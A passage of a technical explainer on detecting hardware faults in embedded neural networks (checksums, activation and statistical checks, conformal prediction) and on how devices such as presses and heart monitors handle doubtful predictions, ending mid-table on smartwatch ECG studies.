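Duplication works best on separate hardware. If a single processor repeats the calculation, a soft error in one run makes the results differ, but a damaged multiplier can give the same wrong answer twice. Both runs also read the same weights, so a flipped bit in a stored weight goes undetected. Some safety microcontrollers contain two processors that execute the same instructions in parallel, but Sharif and colleagues consider these chips too expensive for many products.

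On an ordinary chip, a compiler can duplicate the instructions instead. In Sharif and colleagues' tests, this increased the running time of one common type of layer by 152%, because the chip had to compare the results as well as calculate them twice. The device can also use a smaller second network instead of a full copy. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, one such method, DeepDyve, detects 75 to 99% of faults and adds 6 to 37% to the running time, but the device has to store both networks.

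### Checksums on matrix products

A network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. A checksum can verify a whole layer of this work without repeating it. Take a layer with two inputs, 5 and 6, and the weights [[1, 2], [3, 4]]. Its outputs are:

1 · 5 + 2 · 6 = 17

3 · 5 + 4 · 6 = 39

The outputs add up to 56. There is a second way to get this number. The columns of the weight matrix add up to 4 and 6, and

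4 · 5 + 6 · 6 = 56

The two results must agree, because both add the same four products in a different order. If a flipped bit turns 17 into 25, the outputs add up to 64 and the device detects the error. With integer weights, the device can check for exact equality. Floating-point numbers need a small tolerance for rounding.

The developer calculates the column sums in advance and stores them with the weights, so the check can detect damaged weights as well as bad arithmetic. If the weight 1 becomes 5, the outputs add up to 76, but the stored column sums still give 56. If the device recalculated the column sums from the damaged weights, both sides would give 76 and the check would miss the error.

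Errors can also cancel, as when one output rises by 8 and another falls by 8, leaving the sum unchanged. A single misread input can cause this if the weights in its column add up to 0, as in the first column of [[1, 2], [−1, 4]]. With inputs 5 and 6, the outputs are 17 and 19. If the processor misreads the 5 as a 9 during the multiplication, they become 21 and 15, and the sum is still 36. Sharif and colleagues solve this by multiplying the outputs by different numbers before adding them. Doubling the second output, for example, gives a total of 55 for the correct outputs and 51 for the faulty ones.

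A checksum adds little computation because the work it requires grows more slowly than the layer's own. A layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs needs 16,384 multiplications, and the check adds at most 256. Earlier methods also summed along the rows, which amounts to repeating the entire calculation when the input is a single vector.

#### A detector for microcontrollers

Sharif and colleagues built these checks into a complete protection scheme for small 8-bit networks. Checksums cover the matrix products and the convolutions, which slide small filters over a picture or sound. In the last steps of a layer, the processor adds a constant, rescales the result to 8 bits, applies the activation function and clips the value. Checksums can't cover these steps because rounding and clipping break the equality they rely on, so the scheme performs the steps twice. It also checks that the results are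 stored at the right memory addresses.

In a keyword recogniser without protection, errors in the convolution layers silently changed the output in 14% of runs. Checksums alone cut this to 1.3%, and also duplicating the last steps of the computation cut it to 0.03%.

For the full networks, the results were as follows. The "earlier methods" combine the older checksums with duplicated instructions.

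| Network | Undetected output change, no protection | Undetected output change, new scheme | Extra time, earlier methods | Extra time, new scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector | 35.5% | 0.19% | 136% | 11% |
| Keyword recogniser | 17.5% | 0.03% | 45% | 24% |
| Person detector | 13.7% | 0.18% | 49% | 25% |
| Image classifier | 27.8% | 0.07% | 17% | 14% |

The memory requirement rose by less than 5%. The percentages for the protected networks are corrected for running time, because errors have more time to occur in a program that runs longer. Most of the remaining failures came from software outside the protected layers, such as the code that loads the model and handles its inputs and outputs.

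A lighter version leaves out some of the duplication and adds only 6 to 13% to the running time of the three classifiers. Wrong classes are about as rare as with full protection, occurring in at most 0.004% of runs, but undetected changes to the softmax outputs rise to between 1 and 1.5% of runs. A device that flags predictions by confidence score therefore has good reason to use the full version.

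These figures come from 200,000 simulated runs, each with one flipped bit in a processor register. Sharif and colleagues didn't inject errors into memory, and they counted instructions instead of measuring time on a chip. The 2023 design's mix of checksums and selective duplication is still a sensible starting point for an ordinary microcontroller because it needs no special hardware.

### Checking activation functions

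An activation function transforms each sum before it goes to the next layer. One example is the sigmoid, which turns any number x into a value y between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Rearranging this formula gives an equation that a correct result must satisfy:

y / (1 − y) = e^x

Ahmadi and colleagues check a sigmoid output, σ(x), by testing whether σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) equals e^x. For x = 1, the sigmoid is 0.731, and 0.731/0.269 is about 2.72, which matches e. If a fault makes the processor skip the minus sign in the exponent, it gets 0.269 instead, and the ratio drops to 0.37, which reveals the error. The check takes little extra work because the processor has already calculated most of what it needs for e^x. A similar identity covers the tanh function.

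In simulations, the sigmoid check detected 92 to 99.9% of injected faults. It detected the smallest share when the fault replaced one term of the calculation with a random number. On an 8-bit microcontroller, the check added 0.13% to the running time of the sigmoid and 0.005% to that of tanh. The sigmoid figure is small because the unprotected routine already took 9.9 million clock cycles, to which the check added 13,120. In other tests, the check added proportionally much more time. A hardware version of the sigmoid went from 7 to 9 clock cycles, and a complete network with sigmoids took 56% longer to run on a laptop.

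The method works better with high-precision arithmetic than with 8-bit arithmetic. Ahmadi and colleagues used 64-bit numbers, so they could require agreement to about 14 decimal places. If the device stores y in steps of 1/256, rounding alone can shift y/(1 − y) by almost 0.9 from its correct value of about 20 when x is 3, so the check would have to allow fairly large errors.

Many small networks instead use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The check for ReLU calculates the function for both x and −x and confirms that one result is above 0. This doubles the work. It catches the laser attack that forces the output to 0, but it would accept a 7 where the right answer is 5. None of these checks protects the weights, so they can only supplement error-correcting memory or checksums.

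### Limits on activation ranges

During testing, the developer can record the lowest and highest value that each layer produces on familiar inputs. The device then flags any value outside these limits, or outside a slightly wider range. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a published version that extends the recorded limits by 10%. If a layer normally produces values up to 12, the device will flag a value of 10^30 caused by a flipped exponent bit. The check needs two comparisons per value and very little memory.

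Range limits depend on a gap between normal and faulty values, and 8-bit networks have almost no gap because quantization spreads the normal values over the whole range from −128 to 127. Sharif and colleagues conclude that range limits are ineffective for this reason. For example, a bit flip that turns 5 into 69 stays inside the limits, even if it reverses the prediction.

### Statistics of intermediate results

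A fault can leave every value within its limits and still shift a layer's overall pattern, for example by making too many values positive. Some detectors therefore summarise each layer in one or more numbers and compare these with records from fault-free runs.

#### The Turin online test

Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (*DOC*, 2025) developed a two-stage test at the Polytechnic University of Turin for permanent faults in networks with 32-bit floating-point weights.

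1. After each convolution layer, the device adds up all the outputs. If the sum is more than six standard deviations above its normal mean, the device rejects the inference.
2. If the prediction gets through, the device looks at the gap between the two highest raw scores. When the gap is small, the device runs a few stored test images, for which it knows the fault-free predictions. If any of these predictions has changed, the device reports a fault.

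To test the method, Turco and colleagues injected 4,160 stuck bits, one at a time, into the weights of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and ran it on CIFAR-10. About 645 of these faults changed at least one prediction in a test set of 2,000 images. The results depend on the number of test images. The last column is that number multiplied by 5.5%, the share of inferences that trigger the second stage.

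| Test images | Wrong predictions caught | Dangerous faults caught | Extra inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.53% | 17.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51.3% | 6% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 86.8% | 28% |
| 9 | 99.66% | 91.7% | 50% |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.5% | 116% |

The headline figure of 99.67% counts wrong predictions rather than faults. A few drastic faults, mostly in the highest exponent bit, cause nearly all of these wrong predictions because each one affects many images, and the sums in the first stage catch them easily. But a particular device will probably have just one fault, and its owner needs to know whether the test will find it. The third column is a better guide to that. Even with 21 test images, the method misses about one dangerous fault in thirteen.

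It also more than doubles the average computation at that setting, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the method as lightweight. Five images look like a better choice. Because a permanent fault doesn't go away, a device could also run the test images on a schedule, perhaps once an hour, to spread the extra computation over many predictions. The test images can't reveal a soft error in an intermediate result, because the error is gone by the time they run.

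Turco's *Enhancing AI Systems Safety and Reliability* summarises an extension to networks that label every pixel of a picture. The extension compares the area, position, symmetry and shape of the labelled regions with limits from earlier tests. On 68,000 combinations of pictures and faults, it caught 99.05% of the critical outputs and wrongly flagged 1.83% of the others. The same work found that networks with identical designs responded differently to faults depending on whether they were trained in PyTorch or TensorFlow, so a developer who switches between these software packages should set the limits again.

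#### BARE-AI

BARE-AI builds the monitoring into the accelerator, the part of the chip that runs the network. Counters record statistics for each layer, such as the share of values near zero, the average, the spread and the presence of extreme values. A small classifier compares these statistics with fault-free records to detect whether the weights have changed.

In tests with one random flip in a large image classifier, the detection accuracy was 91.3% and the false alarm rate 4.2%. With eight flips, they improved to 97.4% and 2.9%. The position of the flip made a big difference in 32-bit weights:

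| Flipped bit | Detection accuracy | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 1–2% | 2–3% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5–7% | 5% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 15–20% | 10–15% |

Flips in the fraction change a weight only slightly, so missing them often does little harm. But the fraction takes up 23 of the 32 bits, and if the single flips had fallen evenly on all 32, the figures in the table would imply an average accuracy of about 80%, well below the reported 91.3%. A different number format might explain the gap, but Rahaman and colleagues don't give the format for the single-flip test. They report 95 to 97% for 8-bit image classifiers, but in those tests an attack had already caused severe damage.

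Rahaman and colleagues estimate that their detector adds about 10% more time, less than 3% more energy and less than 4% more chip area. With 20 counters, the extra time drops to 6.3% and the accuracy is 93.6%. However, they measured accuracy in software on a graphics processor, using three classifiers that vote, and estimated the added time, energy and area from a circuit design for a simpler detector, a single tiny network that imitates the vote. They also list the loss among the most useful statistics, but calculating it normally requires the true label, which a device in the field doesn't have.

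The false alarms are a bigger obstacle. If a heart monitor ran such a check on each of the roughly 100,000 heartbeats in a day, a false alarm rate of 4.2% would produce about 4,200 false alarms. Real hardware faults are so rare that practically every alarm would be false. A checksum on integer arithmetic avoids this problem because it never fails on a correct calculation.

### Does low confidence reveal hardware faults?

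The confidence score can help detect some hardware faults, but not all. If a fault scrambles the features, the raw scores may end up close together, and a confidence threshold will flag the prediction.

But a fault can also raise the confidence. Suppose the heart monitor processes a supraventricular beat and calculates raw scores of 2 for normal, 3 for supraventricular, and 0, −1 and −2 for the other classes. Softmax gives the correct prediction a confidence of 0.69. A fault then flips the bit worth 8 in the score for normal, turning the 2 into a 10. The prediction changes to normal, with a confidence of 0.999. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor would have flagged the correct prediction, but it accepts the wrong one.

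In the Turin experiments, the ordinary scores did not indicate whether a fault had occurred. The gap between the two highest raw scores was below the threshold in 5.5% of inferences with a fault and 5.5% of those without one. Small gaps did identify about two thirds of the pictures on which some fault could change the prediction, so low confidence marks predictions that a fault could easily overturn. Turco and colleagues needed the test images to detect the faults themselves.

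Ahmed and Tahoori reach a similar conclusion about the highest raw score, whose values with and without faults overlapped at most of the fault rates they tried. To catch every fault, an earlier method that uses such scores had to raise false alarms on 45 to 69% of CIFAR-10 images and on nearly all images of house numbers.

#### The uncertainty fingerprint

Ahmed and Tahoori instead give the network a second output layer whose only job is to reveal faults:

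1. The developer trains the network as usual on 80% of the training data.
2. The developer then freezes the network, attaches the second output layer to the same features, and trains it on the other 20%. The training loss is (1 − m)², where m is the layer's largest output, so m ends up close to 1 for familiar inputs.
3. On fault-free validation data, the developer records the range that contains most values of m, leaving out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 5%.
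4. The device calculates m with every prediction and flags the prediction if m is outside this range.

The value m is the uncertainty fingerprint. A fault in the shared layers changes the features, which should push m up or down. Since the device checks both ends of the range, it can also catch faults that make the outputs unusually high. The second layer increases the number of weights by at most 5.5% and the number of multiplications by less than 0.05%.

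The tests injected very large numbers of faults into networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. When accuracy had dropped by more than 20%, the method typically flagged close to 100% of inputs. It did much worse with milder damage. On CIFAR-10, when 5% of the weights were stuck, accuracy fell by 2 percentage points and the method flagged only about 20% of inputs. It also flagged 9.7% of inputs when there was no fault. Ahmed and Tahoori regard such mild faults as harmless, which is less reasonable for a heart monitor than for a photo album. In a network with 48,000 bits, like the heart monitor's, a fault rate of 5% means 2,400 bad bits, so the tests give little evidence of how well the method detects a single flip.

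False alarms ranged from 7 to 12.5% of inputs across the four datasets. Most occur because the recorded range excludes 7.5% of fault-free values by design. Widening the range reduced false alarms to 6–9% but lowered detection by about 2 percentage points. Averaging m over many predictions might work better for persistent faults, since they affect every prediction while chance variations cancel out.

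The method also assumes that inputs resemble the training data. An unfamiliar input could move m out of its range even when the hardware works correctly, so an out-of-range m wouldn't show whether the problem is in the electrode or the chip.

#### ProGIP: separating faults from unfamiliar inputs

Joshi's ProGIP is designed to make this distinction. It protects out-of-distribution detectors that run the network twice. After the first run, the detector works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which measures how small changes in the input would affect the detector's score. It uses the gradient to adjust the input slightly, in a way that raises the scores of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones, and then runs the network again.

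Flips in high-order bits produce abnormal values in this process. If a flip in the first run produces a huge raw score, softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1. With ODIN, a common detector, the gradient then drops to almost 0, which hardly ever happens without a fault. With a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, the gradient becomes extremely large. A flip in the second run can push the final confidence score far outside its normal range.

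ProGIP checks the gradient after the backward pass and the confidence score after the second run. It attributes extreme values to a hardware fault and treats a low but plausible score as a sign of an unfamiliar input. This distinction helps developers choose a remedy. They can collect unfamiliar inputs for the next round of training, whereas frequent soft errors may be a reason to raise the chip's voltage.

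Joshi reports that ProGIP detects 98.76% of critical failures and adds 0.81% to the running time. The 0.81% is relative to a detector that already needs two runs and a backward pass, which is too much computation for most microcontrollers. The method also relies on the enormous values that floating-point errors produce. In the 8-bit heart monitor, the flipped bit raised the confidence score to only 0.999. A clear normal beat may well score just as high, in which case no upper limit on confidence could separate the two. A checksum on the last layer would catch the error if the bit flipped during the multiplication.

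## What should the device do with a doubtful prediction?

Uncertainty estimates and error checks are only useful if the device acts on them. The device usually applies a threshold, which the developer chooses by weighing the errors that get through against the correct predictions the device discards. The right response to a flagged prediction depends on where the danger comes from. A press should stop, because its movement is the danger. A patient monitor should report that it has no valid reading, because the illness continues whether or not the monitor works.

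### The trade-off curve

Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions and 50 of them are wrong. The monitor flags the 100 with the lowest confidence scores, and 35 of those are wrong. The device accepts the other 900, which contain 15 errors. The error rate among accepted predictions falls from 5% to 1.7%, at an acceptance rate of 90%. If the monitor had flagged 100 predictions at random, it would have caught about five errors, and the error rate would have stayed at about 5%.

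A stricter threshold lowers both the error rate and the acceptance rate. The table continues the example with invented numbers:

| Flagged | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Acceptance rate | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 22 | 28 | 95% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 35 | 15 | 90% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 43 | 7 | 80% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 47 | 3 | 60% | 0.5% |

The first 100 flags catch 35 errors and discard 65 correct predictions, while the last 200 catch only four errors and discard 196 correct ones. The remaining three errors have high confidence scores, so the device can remove them only by also rejecting most of its correct predictions.

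Scholz and colleagues measured this trade-off on photographs of traffic signs. Rejecting every prediction with a softmax output below 0.8 removed 14.8% of the inputs and 76% of the errors. The error rate among accepted predictions fell from 9.5% to 2.7%. Their separate monitoring network caught 78% of the errors but rejected 45% of the inputs. However, it caught some highly confident errors, which a confidence threshold always accepts.

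The error rate also depends on what the developer divides by. In the example, 15 errors are 1.7% of the accepted predictions but 1.5% of all predictions. The second rate is how often an undetected error reaches the machine or patient. A monitor can make this rate very small by flagging almost every prediction, so it is hard to interpret without the acceptance rate.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

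If the confidence score p is calibrated, the developer can calculate the threshold from the costs. Accepting a prediction leads to an error with probability 1 − p, while a flag always costs the same. The device should therefore flag the prediction when:

p < 1 − (cost of a flag / cost of an undetected error)

If an undetected error is 20 times as harmful as a flag, the threshold is 0.95. Calibration matters most here, because if predictions with a score of 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, their error rate is three times the intended 5%.

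The idea of rejecting doubtful classifications dates back at least to C.-K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, which Scholz and colleagues cite. In a safety application, it is difficult to put a price on an injury, so developers may find it easier to set a limit on errors and look for a threshold that meets it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. Instead of a single class, it gives a set of classes that should contain the true one in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment*, describe the standard procedure, which works like this with a simple score:

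1. The developer runs the network on n labelled calibration examples that it did not see in training.
2. For each example, the developer calculates 1 − p_true, where p_true is the softmax output for the true class. A high value means the network fitted the example badly.
3. The developer sorts these values and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a 90% target, α is 0.1.
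4. For each new input, the device lists every class y with 1 − p_y ≤ q.

The guarantee is:

P(true class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration heartbeats and a 90% target, k is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest value, q, is 0.8. The prediction set contains every class with a softmax output of at least 0.2. For the heartbeat from the earlier softmax example, with 0.69 for normal and 0.25 for supraventricular, the set contains both classes, so the device flags it. For a beat with 0.95 for normal, the set contains one class, and the device accepts it. With a lower q, a set can also be empty, which is another reason to flag the input. The device only has to store q and make one comparison per class.

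The guarantee holds because the new beat's value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, provided the beat is of the same kind as the 99 calibration beats. In 90 of those places, the value is no higher than the 90th calibration value, so the set contains the true class.

This argument requires the calibration and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. According to *FedCF* (2025), this condition is weaker than requiring independent examples from the same distribution. But it still fails if the calibration heartbeats come from resting patients and the new ones come from a runner with a loose electrode.

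#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% target is an average over all inputs. If 950 of 1,000 beats are normal and 50 are supraventricular, the sets could leave out the true class for all 50 supraventricular beats and still meet the target by including it for 900 of the normal ones. Huang and colleagues point out that, without strong assumptions about the data, it is generally impossible to guarantee the target for every individual input unless the set always lists every class.

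A 90% target also does not mean that 90% of the accepted predictions are right. Suppose the device accepts 800 of 1,000 predictions because their sets contain exactly one class. If all 100 misses that the target permits are among those 800, then 12.5% of the accepted predictions are wrong.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. With 99 calibration examples, the actual share of prediction sets containing the true class typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 19 examples by 6 or 7. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) finds that this variation can make the standard guarantee a poor indicator of what a particular predictor will achieve, and proposes a correction for small datasets.

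#### Limiting accepted errors

Conformal risk control applies the same reasoning to other kinds of failure, including the one that matters most here: a wrong prediction that the device accepts. The developer lowers the confidence threshold as far as possible while this condition still holds on the n calibration examples:

(wrong predictions accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For a new exchangeable input, the probability of an accepted error is then at most α. With 1,000 calibration examples and a limit of 2%, the threshold can let through at most 19 errors, because (19 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) is just under 2%. The threshold in the first example let through 15, so the developer could relax it slightly and accept more predictions.

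The limit applies to errors as a share of all predictions, not only the accepted ones. How strict it can be depends on the number of examples. Even a threshold that lets through no errors on 1,000 examples supports a limit of only about 0.1%.

### When field data differ from calibration data

The guarantee can fail badly when the data change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with prediction sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Four of the five met that target on test data from the original source. On records from a different group of patients, the sets contained the right answer only 21 to 25% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

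Differences between patients can be enough to break the guarantee. In *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) studied classifying seizures from brain signals. Personalised calibration raised the share of prediction sets containing the right answer by more than 20 percentage points, while the sets stayed about the same size. A heart monitor might benefit from similar calibration, for example on a short recording that a clinic labels when fitting the device.

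Drift detection doesn't show how much of the guarantee still holds. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain classification tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of prediction sets that contained the right answer fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard drift measures detected a change in all eight tasks, but their values were almost unrelated to the size of the drop. A device that detects drift should therefore treat its old threshold as unreliable until someone checks it on new labelled data.

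#### A test with wrist sensors

Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, tested conformal flags on the kind of signal a smartwatch records. They trained two atrial fibrillation detectors on optical pulse signals from 34 patients who wore a wrist device during cardiac rehabilitation. One was a neural network that received the pulse signal directly, and the other used measures of irregular rhythm and an index of signal quality.

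The test used simulated 25-second signals, half of them with atrial fibrillation, and added disturbances of 4, 8 or 12 seconds. The table shows the results for 12-second disturbances. Sensitivity is the share of signals with atrial fibrillation that the detector recognised, including flagged ones. The flags come from conformal prediction with a 90% target.

| Disturbance | Sensitivity, network | Flagged, network | Sensitivity, rhythm measures | Flagged, rhythm measures |
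|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 3% | 0.94 | 7% |
| Sensor shifts on the skin | 0.40 | 6% | 0.63 | 34% |
| Forearm movement | 0.67 | 4% | 0.75 | 30% |
| Hand movement | 0.76 | 4% | 0.80 | 28% |
| Poor skin contact | 0.85 | 4% | 0.81 | 26% |

When the sensor shifted, the network missed 60% of the signals with atrial fibrillation, but the device flagged only 6% of its predictions. Even if every flag had been on a missed case, about four fifths of the misses would have gone unflagged. The detector based on rhythm measures also missed many cases, but it flagged more predictions when the disturbance lasted longer, which may be partly because it uses signal quality as an input. Sološenko and colleagues suggest combining a signal-quality index with the network's features in its later layers.

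The flags helped more with false positives, signals wrongly classified as atrial fibrillation. Discarding flagged predictions removed 6 to 12% of them for the network and 36 to 64% for the other detector. The disturbances were artificial, with properties taken from real recordings, so the exact percentages may differ on a real wrist. Still, the test shows why a developer should count missed errors under realistic disturbances instead of relying on the 90% target.

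### Measuring again and waiting for agreement

If the cause of the doubt is likely to pass, the device can repeat the measurement. For example, if a picture is blurred, the next one may be sharp. Repeating the measurement is safe only if the situation can't become dangerous in the meantime. A blood-pressure monitor can usually wait a minute, but a robot arm moving towards someone could hit them in that time.

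The device can also wait until several predictions agree. Suppose a heart monitor wrongly classifies 5% of normal beats as abnormal. At 70 beats a minute, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms a day. If the errors were independent and the monitor waited for three abnormal results in a row, it would raise about 13. But a loose electrode can spoil many beats in a row, so real errors are rarely independent.

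Waiting also causes missed events. If the network recognises 80% of abnormal beats, it recognises three in a row only 51% of the time, and a device that waits for three in a row will never report an isolated extra beat. A rule that looks for three abnormal results among the last five would tolerate some misses but raise more false alarms.

A machine should require more evidence before taking an action that would be dangerous if the prediction were wrong. For example, a robot arm could stop after one "person" result but restart only after 20 "no person" results in a row. Stopping by mistake delays production by a few seconds, while restarting by mistake could injure someone.

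### Falling back to a simpler rule

A simpler rule can take over when a prediction is doubtful. Scholz and colleagues mention a verified safety path as the alternative to acting on an untrustworthy prediction. For the robot arm, this could be a laser scanner that stops the arm whenever anything enters the area. The scanner can't distinguish a worker from a pallet, so it stops the arm more often than necessary, but it doesn't depend on the network recognising a person.

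A heart monitor that can't classify beats may still be able to count them and raise an alarm if the rate is very high or low. This gives the patient some protection, but the monitor won't detect an arrhythmia at a normal rate. The display should therefore show that the monitor isn't classifying beats.

As with a second sensor, the fallback must not be affected by whatever made the prediction doubtful. A simpler algorithm that uses images from the same dirty lens may also miss the worker.

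### Sending the input to a larger model

Said and Landsiedel's EdgeBoost uses a small network on the device and a large one on a remote server. After temperature scaling, the device subtracts the second-highest softmax output from the highest. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the device accepts its own prediction. Otherwise, it sends the picture to the server.

The small network in the main tests was MobileNetV3-Small, with 2.5 million weights. The large one was a version of EfficientNetV2, with 119 million weights for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and 21 million for the car photographs. The last column shows how many pictures the device had to send to match the large network's accuracy.

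| Pictures | Accuracy, device alone | Accuracy, server alone | Sent to match the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 90% | 45% |
| ImageNet | 67.5% | 86% | 73% |
| Car photographs | 57% | 88% | 80% |

Sending fewer pictures still improves accuracy. With the least accurate microcontroller network, sending 40% of the ImageNet pictures raised accuracy from about 40% to 68%. But when the device accepted every prediction with a difference of at least 0.6, 10 to 15% of those predictions were wrong, depending on the dataset. That error rate may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but not for deciding whether a robot is allowed to move.

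Sending only the doubtful pictures to a server, instead of every picture, reduces the average time per ImageNet picture from 148 to 124 milliseconds. Said and Landsiedel calculated this from published processing times for a phone and a server, plus an assumed network delay of 50 milliseconds. A picture takes 16 milliseconds if the device accepts its own prediction, but 164 if it then sends the picture to the server, which is longer than sending it straight away. A safety function has to meet its time limit even in these slower cases. Said and Landsiedel give no energy figures, so the effect on a battery is unknown.

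Huang and colleagues warn that confidence thresholds for sending inputs to a server have no formal guarantee. Their method controls the average share of locally handled inputs whose prediction sets meet a chosen target. However, it evaluates those sets using the large model's probabilities, so it can't detect errors the large model also makes. It also selects from a batch of inputs, which doesn't suit a machine that must react to each picture immediately.

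A larger model helps when the small one lacks the capacity to classify a clear picture, but it can't restore a worker's outline that fog has hidden. The connection to the larger model may also fail, so the device still needs a safe response of its own.

### Waking a second processor on the device

In *Uncertainty-triggered wake-up enables energy-efficient, error-resilient edge AI with memristor front ends*, Ballet, Romdhane and colleagues (2026) avoid the radio connection by placing both stages on the device. A memristor is an electronic component whose resistance stores information without power. Their memristor chip examines every heartbeat, while an ordinary processor (CPU) sleeps until needed.

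The chip sorts beats into four classes: normal beats, two kinds of conduction block and beats paced by a pacemaker. It uses four measurements of the signal's frequencies. For each class, it looks up a stored number for each measurement and adds the four numbers. The class with the highest total wins. The CPU wakes up in three cases:

- The winning class is abnormal.
- "Normal" ties with an abnormal class.
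- The output is invalid because a class has a probability of exactly zero, which the stored model never produces unless something has gone wrong.

The CPU then runs a neural network with about 10,000 weights on 32 measurements of the same beat, and that network's prediction is final. The zero test also detects some hardware faults, so a faulty chip can trigger this second prediction instead of causing an undetected error.

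To test this, Ballet and colleagues degraded the memristor chip. The F1 score in the table, averaged over the three abnormal classes, combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The energy figures are based on the assumptions that an input arrives every 2 milliseconds and that 1% of inputs are abnormal.

| Condition of the chip | F1, chip alone | F1, with wake-up | Normal beats that wake the CPU | Energy per input |
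|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.9% | 0.10 µJ |
| Weakly programmed memory | 0.64 | 0.98 | 22.5% | 0.76 µJ |
| Low supply voltage | 0.73 | 0.99 | 77.3% | 2.5 µJ |

The wake-up rule preserves accuracy even when the chip works badly, but the CPU then wakes much more often. In normal operation, 99.8% of abnormal beats woke the CPU, and the other 0.2% passed as normal without a second check.

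One inference on the memristor chip takes 2 nanojoules, while waking the CPU and running the network takes 3.2 microjoules, 1,600 times as much. With an input every 2 milliseconds, the system uses 34 times less energy than running the CPU's network on every input. But heartbeats arrive about once a second, and the electronics that stay on between them use 2.9 microjoules per beat, almost as much as waking the CPU, so the best setting cuts energy use only by a factor of 2.4. The saving would also shrink for someone with a pacemaker, because every paced beat wakes the CPU.

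Ballet and colleagues measured the energy use of the physical memristor chip, but the energy figures for the CPU and the rest of the digital electronics come from simulations of a 22-nanometre chip. A programmable test board did the work of those digital parts. Other equipment detected the beats and calculated their frequencies, and the energy figures don't include this. As in Busia and colleagues' test, the training and test data shared patients, which inflates the accuracy.

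### Asking a person

A person can help if the decision can wait and the device provides enough information. In the access system described earlier, the gate can stay closed while a guard looks at the camera image. Nobody enters the hazardous area in the meantime, so the delay is only inconvenient.

The device has to keep its requests for human review to a manageable number. A heart monitor that accepts 90% of its predictions would flag about 10,000 beats a day in a patient whose heart rate is 70 beats a minute. No clinician could review them all, and constant requests would add to the alarm burden in hospitals. The device should combine flags from the same period into one request and include the recorded signal. If nobody answers within a set time, it should fall back to a safe response.

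### Stopping a press and silencing a monitor

If the device can't tell whether a hand is under a press, stopping the movement removes the main danger. The stop has to work even if the device fails, so the press can require a continuous permission signal and stop when a broken wire or a crashed processor interrupts it. The press also needs enough time and distance to stop before a hand reaches the dangerous area, and a brake to keep its upper part from falling.

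A camera that takes 10 pictures a second produces 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If the monitor flagged 1% of them and stopped the machine each time, there could be up to 2,880 stops. Waiting for five flagged pictures in a row would prevent many of these, but it takes half a second. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 80 centimetres in that time, so the protected area would have to extend 80 centimetres further. A robot arm could slow down at the first flag and stop if the flags continue.

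A patient monitor has no such safe stop, because the danger comes from the patient's condition. Silence is especially dangerous because a nurse also hears nothing when the patient is well.

The monitor therefore needs a separate signal for "no valid reading". It shouldn't keep displaying the last good heart rate as if it were current, or replace a doubtful result with "normal". If the problem lasts longer than a set time, the monitor should alert someone to check the electrodes and the patient. It can also send regular status messages to the nurses' station, so that if the monitor fails completely, the messages stop and the station raises an alarm.

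## How well do such flags work in medical monitoring, and what do the rules require?

Smartwatches with an ECG app flag their own doubtful results. The wearer holds a finger on the watch for 30 seconds, and the app reports normal rhythm (sinus rhythm), atrial fibrillation (AF) or some form of "inconclusive". In clinical studies, about one recording in six is inconclusive. Medical-device rules require the manufacturer to justify the risk that remains, but they set no limit on inconclusive results and no single failure rate for all devices.

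### Inconclusive results in consumer ECG apps

Manufacturers keep their algorithms secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether an inconclusive result comes from a confidence threshold, a signal-quality check or a fixed limit on heart rate. In each case the app does not classify the recording, which has the same effect for the wearer as a flag.

*Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings* (Weidlich, Mannhart and colleagues, 2023) compared four devices on 206 patients at a hospital in Basel. The patients were there for heart-rhythm procedures, and 60 of them were in AF at the time. They made a recording with each device while seated, shortly after a full hospital ECG that served as the reference. The devices left 133 of the 824 recordings (16%) unclassified.

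Other comparisons give similar overall figures but rank the devices differently. *Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* (Abu-Alrub, Strik and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of three watches on 200 patients. *Evaluation of the performance and reliability of a smartwatch* reports two studies by Mannhart and colleagues. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* (Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) pools results from 18 studies.

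| Share of recordings inconclusive | AliveCor | Apple | Fitbit | Samsung | Withings |
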